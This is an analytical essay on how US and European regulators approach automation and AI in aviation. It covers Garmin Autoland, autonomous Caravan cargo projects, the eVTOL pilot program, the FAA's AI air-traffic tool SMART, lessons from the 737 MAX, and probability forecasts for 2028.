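Garmin has gone furthest by automating only emergencies. If the pilot of a small plane collapses, a passenger can press a button, and Garmin's Autoland chooses an airport, announces the emergency by radio, lands and stops the engine. The FAA first approved it in 2020. Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX Turboprop*, reports that the FAA approved it for that plane on September 30, and that the approval also activated the system on those already delivered.

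An emergency system is easier to justify because it is rarely needed. Suppose a pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours and the system fails once in 1,000 uses. The two would coincide once in a billion flight hours. To match that rate, an automated system that flies every trip could fail only once in a billion hours. Garmin also had to guard against Autoland taking over from a healthy pilot, but the pilot can switch it off.

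Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, wants to automate the whole flight of the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine plane that often carries cargo. It chose conventional software with predictable behaviour so that it could use existing rules, and the FAA accepted its certification plan in 2023. *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the company demonstrated the system at Albuquerque's airport in October 2026. The remote pilot was about 900 miles away in Mountain View, California, and a safety pilot was on board.

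Merlin, a Boston company that is also automating the Caravan, first sought certification in New Zealand and agreed on a plan with the regulator there in 2023. Delivery-drone companies had gone abroad for similar reasons. Merlin also has American military contracts, which bring in money before civil approval.

Airliners are also getting more automation, but they still have pilots. They have been able to land automatically since the 1960s. In October 2026 the FAA proposed special conditions, meaning extra requirements for an unusual design, for an automated takeoff system on an Embraer passenger jet. *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the conditions cover the runway distance needed if the aircraft raises its nose at a slightly different speed than planned.

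None of these companies has started selling flights first and argued about the law afterwards. Like delivery-drone companies, they depend on insurers, and the FAA can ground their aircraft and suspend their pilots' licences. They also have no regular passengers who would miss the service if it stopped.

### The American programme for new aircraft

The US government has created a supervised way to fly aircraft before they are certified. A June 2025 executive order set up the eVTOL Integration Pilot Program, named for electric aircraft that take off and land vertically. The program pairs manufacturers with state and local governments to fly real missions, and the FAA will use the results to write rules. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reports that officials chose eight projects in March and that these now span 28 states.

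The programme's first flights, in July, carried a genetically modified pig heart from Virginia to Baltimore in two of Beta Technologies' electric planes. At the end of August, the helicopter company Bristow made the programme's first uncrewed flights, in Louisiana, using Elroy Air's Chaparral, a hybrid-electric cargo aircraft. AIN calls the aircraft autonomous, while AirPro News' *FAA Completes First Remotely Piloted eVTOL Cargo Flight* (2026) calls it remotely piloted. Both can be true, because software can control the aircraft while a person on the ground supervises and can intervene.

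Joby, which is developing an air taxi, sent an automated Caravan across the country under the programme. The company said the safety pilot did not touch the controls on the eastbound crossing.

Demonstrations like these can reveal practical problems with radio links, airports and weather, but they are weak evidence of safety. A thousand flight hours without an accident would show with 95 percent confidence only that the accident rate was below about one in 330 hours. Private flying in the United States has roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 hours. The programme also does not exempt companies from certification, and the FAA has not yet certified any eVTOL. Uber had expected to start its air taxi service in 2023, but nobody in the United States bought a ticket for an eVTOL air taxi in 2026.

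### AI on the ground

Airlines can use AI to plan crew schedules, predict demand or choose routes without certifying the software, because its output affects the aircraft only through licensed people and approved procedures. Alaska Airlines has used AI since 2021 to suggest routes to its dispatchers, who decide whether to accept them. In maintenance, software can compare an engine's readings with those of a simulated engine and recommend replacing a part early. But replacing a part later than the approved schedule allows requires the regulator's agreement.

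EASA proposes a similar distinction for companies' AI tools. A tool may not need separate approval if someone fully and independently checks its output, but it should need approval if people rely on the output for safety without checking it. The distinction is sensible in principle, but EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, as Uber's fatal self-driving crash showed.

AI could enter the cockpit through tablets. The FAA lets airline crews use some apps on portable devices without certifying the software, if a failure would have no more than a minor effect. Private pilots need even less permission. A pilot can also ask a general-purpose chatbot about flying in icy conditions, and a wrong answer could contribute to a crash.

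The most ambitious ground system is the FAA's SMART platform, which uses AI to help manage air traffic. *Bedford* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the agency used part of it in November to monitor a test flight of SpaceX's Starship rocket, and that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, is also considering AI for weather prediction and for certifying new aircraft. Because the FAA both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, it can introduce such a tool without an outside regulator's approval. Its AI roadmap covers aircraft but not the efficient use of airspace.

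In October, twenty-three House Democrats asked Congress's audit office to review SMART. They feared that it could interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information", according to *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026). The concern is reasonable, though a tool that suggests delaying a departure is much less dangerous than one that tells two aircraft how to avoid each other. The members will be better able to demand answers once their party controls the House.

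### Is approval too slow?

Slow approval may lead to avoidable deaths. Private planes crash far more often than airliners, often because the pilot loses control or flies into bad weather, and better automation could prevent some of these deaths. A system that fails once in a million hours would be unacceptable in an airliner but might make a type of flying that has a fatal accident every 100,000 hours much safer. Applying airliner standards to such a system would make people less safe, which is a good reason to base the standard on the risk of the flight.

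Companies complain more about uncertainty. Members of both parties support the Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act, which would speed up certification of new kinds of aircraft (Inman, Fischer et al., 2026, *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*). The bill would make the FAA publish plans to improve issue papers, use industry standards as far as safety allows and turn repeated decisions into stable policy. In June, the FAA proposed a similar change for airliners, which would add frequently used approvals to its general standards (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*).

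The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known example of the dangers of haste. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the aircraft might stall. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings led to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

MCAS had no learned model, and it broadly did what its requirements specified. The mistake came earlier, when Boeing classed a false activation in normal flight as "major" instead of "catastrophic". Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. It also made MCAS much more powerful during development without keeping all the relevant FAA staff up to date. The FAA had delegated much of the review to Boeing's employees.

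The 737 MAX is therefore evidence against trusting a manufacturer's account, but also that prior approval can fail. Checking code against requirements for longer would not have helped if the requirements were wrong. In 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, and the FAA's *N 8110.120* provides guidance on how manufacturers should identify that information in their applications.

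After-the-fact enforcement did not work well either. Following the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. In aviation, regulators who wait for evidence of harm can end up waiting for another plane full of people to crash. The bill's plans for clearer policy seem worthwhile, but the MAX crashes are a strong reason not to save time by reviewing hazard assessments less closely.

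### Three forecasts for the end of 2028

These are judgements about the United States unless stated otherwise.

Airlines will almost certainly still be able to use AI for scheduling and maintenance planning without the FAA approving each model (about 97 percent). The FAA will probably still be using SMART or a successor to advise traffic managers (about 85 percent). A critical audit might lead to restrictions on the system, and a collision that investigators linked to its advice probably would. There is only about a 3 percent chance that AI will routinely give instructions to airliners without a controller's approval.

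Cargo and remotely piloted aircraft are harder to predict. There is about a 45 percent chance that the FAA will certify a system that can fly a Caravan-sized plane from takeoff to landing in normal use, even if a pilot must stay on board. There is about a 20 percent chance of regular commercial cargo flights with nobody aboard, using aircraft too large for the proposed Part 108 drone rule. These flights would also need an approved way to avoid other aircraft and cope with a lost radio link. Certification of Reliable Robotics' system by the end of 2027 would raise the chance of such flights to perhaps 40 percent. A crash that killed someone on the ground would lower it to about 5 percent, even if the company had followed every rule.

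Passenger flight decks will change least. There is about a 2 percent chance that American or European regulators will let airlines routinely fly large passenger jets with one pilot at the controls while the other sleeps. If EASA brought its 2030 date forward, that would be the clearest sign that this estimate is too low. There is also about a 2 percent chance that either regulator will approve a neural network whose failure alone could destroy an airliner.

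Less critical uses are more likely to be approved. There is about a 65 percent chance that the FAA or EASA will have approved a neural network for an advisory function in a crewed aircraft, such as spotting a runway or other traffic, and about an 80 percent chance that the FAA will have approved Embraer's automated takeoff system. EASA has about a 70 percent chance of adopting its general AI standard in some form. The chance of final FAA guidance on learned models is about 35 percent, but it would rise considerably if the FAA published a draft by the end of 2027.
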